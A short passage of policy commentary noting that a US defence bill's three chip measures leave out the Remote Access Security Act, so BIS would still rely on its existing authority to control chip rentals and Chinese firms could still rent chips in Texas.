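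The defence bill's three chip measures do not include the Remote Access Security Act. If the bill passes with only those three, BIS will still have to rely on its power over the movement and use of chips to control rentals abroad, and Chinese companies will still be able to rent chips in Texas.
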